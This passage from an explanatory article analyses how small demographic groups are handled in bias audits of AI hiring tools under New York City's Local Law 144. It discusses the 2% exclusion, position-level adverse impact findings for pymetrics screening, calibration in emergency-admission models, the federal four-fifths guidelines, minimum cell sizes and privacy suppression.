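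Neither collection is a random sample of hiring tools. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, auditors reported that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so the published results may be more favourable than the unpublished ones.

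Missing information about race and sex makes small groups even harder to assess. Some applicants had unknown race or sex in 83% of the audits, and the city does not allow auditors to infer these attributes. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the unknown applicants could matter. If a group has a known applicants, s of them selected, and x people have unknown attributes, the group's true selection rate lies between

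s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them. The upper limit is the rate if they all belong to it and the tool selected them. With 100 unknown applicants, a group of 1,000 with a known selection rate of 50% could have a true rate between 45% and 55%. For a group of 10 with the same known rate, the range is 5% to 95%.

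Under this assumption, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the reported impact ratios. The assumption is extreme because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When Gerchick and colleagues instead divided them among groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Reporting the selection rate of the unknown applicants, which the law does not require, would narrow both ranges.

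Auditors without enough real data may use "test data", for which the city sets no requirements. About 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated scores with a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such data can fill all 14 cells but don't show how the tool treats real people.

### Should auditors drop the 2% exclusion?

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, argue that the city should abolish the exclusion because it omits the groups the law should protect. Native American men and women each make up about 0.11% of the city's population, and Pacific Islander men and women about 0.02% each. Men and women of two or more races also fall below 2%. An audit whose applicants matched the city's population could therefore leave out 6 of the 14 cells, which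 represent about 250,000 New Yorkers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits and auditing software and could benefit from stricter requirements.

That is a serious objection to a cut-off based on shares, because in a large audit some of these cells would contain thousands of people. But Galdon Clavell and González Sendino overstate the problem when they call the exclusion systematic, since auditors may still report the ratios and must publish the counts and rates. Abolishing the exclusion would also do little for the smallest groups. If applicants matched the city's population, an audit would need about 600,000 of them to include 97 Pacific Islander men, enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

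According to Wright and colleagues, the city adopted the exclusion because it worried that low statistical power would distort results. The concern is valid, particularly when a tiny group's rate is the benchmark for all the others. But readers can still overinterpret the rate when it is published without the ratio. Reporting an interval would address the problem more directly.

Auditors have also disagreed about whether an excluded group can set the benchmark. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained one that did. Most of these ratios came from one auditor's way of aggregating data. Another audit apparently used the highest rate among groups with more than 2% of the data as its benchmark, so a smaller group with a higher rate got a ratio above 1. This breaks the city's definition but makes statistical sense, because it keeps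 small groups in the report without letting a handful of people lower other groups' ratios.

### Combining employers and positions

The city allows an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different types of jobs. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Combining data increases the counts in small cells, but it merges decisions that may have little in common. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained.

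*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured what this kind of merging can hide, using 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used screening software from pymetrics, which assesses applicants through online games and recommends some of them. With all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates, 0.90, passed the four-fifths rule, as did the ratios for every other racial group.

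The results differed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the positions they could assess for Black applicants, 10.6% had adverse impact, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

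Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the difference with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Averaging the two patterns cancels them out, as it did for groups A and B within "other". Here the people in the merged group share a race, but the decisions come from different models for different jobs.

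Bommasani and colleagues included a position if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, but they describe no separate minimum for each racial group. They relied on the significance test to deal with small groups and applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions. The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants.

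The test is unreliable for very small groups because it uses the normal approximation. If 58% of a large comparison group is recommended for a position, the uncorrected test would flag the position if its only three Black applicants were all rejected, although chance would produce that result about 7% of the time. With the correction, the test would require roughly six rejections out of six, which makes such false alarms much less likely.

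A small group can also hide a disparity that affects a larger one, because the test compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, however small that group is. Suppose a system recommends 40% of 200 Black applicants and 60% of 500 white applicants for a position, a clearly significant difference. If the only Hispanic applicant were also recommended, Hispanic applicants would have the highest rate, 100%. The test would then compare the 200 Black applicants with one person and find no significant difference. An auditor can avoid this by choosing a large comparison group in advance.

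In an appendix to the study, Bommasani and colleagues also examine combinations of race and gender for the four largest racial groups. They conclude that the disparities resemble those for each racial group as a whole, regardless of gender.

| Group | Recommended | Average impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Applications to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 0.84 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
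| Black women | 53.0% | 0.80 | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 0.81 | 9.7% | 35.4% |

Dividing Black applicants by gender barely changes the share recommended but lowers the impact ratio, so the benchmark, which is the highest rate of any group, must have risen. Each position now has more groups that could have the highest rate. Some of the rise may be real, but splitting applicants into more and smaller groups also raises the highest observed rate by chance. The larger share of applications affected is therefore not good evidence that Black women or Black men fare worse than Black applicants as a whole.

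Analysing positions separately makes the estimates much less precise. Black women submitted about 68,000 applications in the data, more than enough for a precise overall rate, but only about 39 per position on average. With 39 applications, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. Smaller groups, such as Native American women, would have far fewer applicants per position, and the study reports no results for them at this level.

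Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact by position, which they note may conflict with New York City's guidance on combining data. A sensible compromise is to report each position separately where the data allow it and partially pool similar positions where they do not. The combined rate can still be useful if nobody treats it as evidence that every position is fair. The data do not include race for about 60% of applicants, so even the position-level results probably miss some disparities.

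### A lower minimum in emergency care

In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) used past records to train models that predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. They did not audit a system in use. They adjusted the models to reduce errors either for each race and gender separately or for every combination of race and gender that made up at least 0.1% of the data. That minimum is one-twentieth of New York City's and equals about 160 of the 160,016 visits in their adult dataset and 22 of the 22,222 in their children's dataset.

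In the adult data, adjusting for combinations of attributes reduced the average calibration error across groups from 0.083 to 0.065, while adjusting for each attribute separately reduced it to 0.074. Calibration error measures how far predicted risks are from actual admission rates. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

A 2% minimum would have excluded groups with plenty of data. Asian patients made 5,979 of the adult visits, or 3.7%, so Asian men, Asian women or both must have been below 2%. Lett and colleagues found that adjusting for combinations reduced the calibration error for Asian men from 0.091 to 0.062, one of the largest improvements in the study.

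At the other extreme, a minimum of 0.1% admits groups with too little data to assess. For non-Hispanic Native American boys in the children's dataset, the false negative rate fell from 13.4% to 10.3%, with 95% intervals of 0% to 32% and 0% to 29%. The dataset contains only 11 admissions of Native American children, so one missed patient changes the rate by at least 9 points. Lett and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for this improvement, but it comes from 100 random splits of the same records. It is evidence that the method tended to help on those children, but little evidence that it would help future patients. Readers can see how weak the evidence is because the study gives the intervals instead of leaving the group out.

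### Small numbers in the federal guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, ask employers to check each job for adverse impact at least once a year, for every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the employer's relevant workforce. Unlike New York City's cut-off, this threshold does not depend on who is in the dataset, but it is no better as a measure of precision.

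The agencies' official questions and answers from 1979 add a simple test for results based on small numbers. Suppose an employer selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The rates are 15% and 10%, so the impact ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. But if the employer had selected one more woman and one fewer man, women would have had the higher rate. When selecting one different person would reverse the result, the agencies generally consider enforcement inappropriate.

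The test is easy to apply, but it identifies only the most fragile results. In the hiring example with 0 selections out of 6 and 60 out of 200, moving one selection to the small cell gives rates of 17% and 29.5%. The small cell still has the lower rate, so the result passes the test, even though chance alone would produce no selections out of 6 about 12% of the time.

These provisions may soon disappear. Law360 reported that the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, though the provisions still apply until a rescission takes effect. Local Law 144 has its own impact ratio definition and 2% clause, so a federal rescission would not change either. Raghavan and Kim explain that courts also use statistical tests that don't depend on the guidelines, such as Fisher's exact test, to decide whether a practice appears to have had a disparate impact and needs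 further scrutiny.

### Choosing a minimum

The table applies three kinds of minimum to the same cells. The precision requirement is a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points when the selection rate is near 50%.

| Cell | Share of at least 2% | At least 30 people | Margin of at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 500 | meets it | too small | too small (±31) |
| 17 of 2,571 | too small | too small | too small (±24) |
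| 60 of 2,000 | meets it | meets it | too small (±13) |
| 160 of 160,016 | too small | meets it | meets it (±8) |
| 19,000 of 1,000,000 | too small | meets it | meets it (±0.7) |

A share-based minimum gets the first and last cells backwards. Its main advantage is that it limits the number of ratios in a report without requiring any statistics. A count-based minimum is equally simple and more closely related to precision, but unlike a precision-based minimum, it does not account for the metric or how common the outcome is.

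An auditor who uses a precision-based minimum should calculate the margin of error from a rate fixed in advance, such as 50% or the overall selection rate. If the auditor used the cell's own rate, a cell with no selections would have a Wald margin of zero and meet the minimum, however small it was.

Even a good minimum count should not govern every use of a cell. A cell of 17 is too small to set the benchmark for other groups or to support a finding of equal treatment, but the auditor can still publish its count, rate and interval. If the tool selected 7 of the 17, the exact 95% interval runs from 18% to 67%. Readers can see from this interval that the audit can't rule out severe exclusion, whereas they might take a blank cell to mean that there was nothing to find. Publishing the count and rate also lets others combine the results with next year's.

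### Withholding small cells for privacy

Auditors can show the noise in a small cell by adding an interval, but they may still need to withhold the cell to protect privacy. A selection rate of 0%, like that of the six Roma applicants mentioned earlier, reveals every applicant's result, as does a rate of 100%. This is more serious if the outcome is a diagnosis or an arrest. Health agencies often suppress small counts for this reason. For example, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services generally prohibits publishing counts from 1 to 10 based on its patient data.

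An interval does not protect privacy. A reader who sees an exact interval of 0% to 46% could work out that it came from zero selections out of six. New York City's exclusion does not protect privacy either, because the employer must still publish the number of applicants and their rate.

Hiding one cell may not be enough, because readers can sometimes recover it from published totals. In the city's larger example, suppose the auditor withholds the results for the 17 Native American women but publishes the total for all women, 555 selected out of 1,181. The other six cells for women add up to 548 selected out of 1,164, so a reader can subtract to get the withheld result, 7 out of 17. A reader could do the same with the totals for Native Americans. To block both calculations, the auditor would have to withhold four cells, such as the men and women of two racial groups, and would lose information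 about larger groups.

Merging cells protects privacy better than leaving a single cell blank, provided that readers cannot recover the original counts by subtracting from the published totals. However, opposite disparities in the merged cells may cancel out. One solution is to give a regulator or independent auditor the full counts in confidence and publish only the merged results. The public report should then state which cells the auditor withheld for privacy and which were too small to support a conclusion, because the auditor may already have measured a disparity in a cell withheld for privacy.
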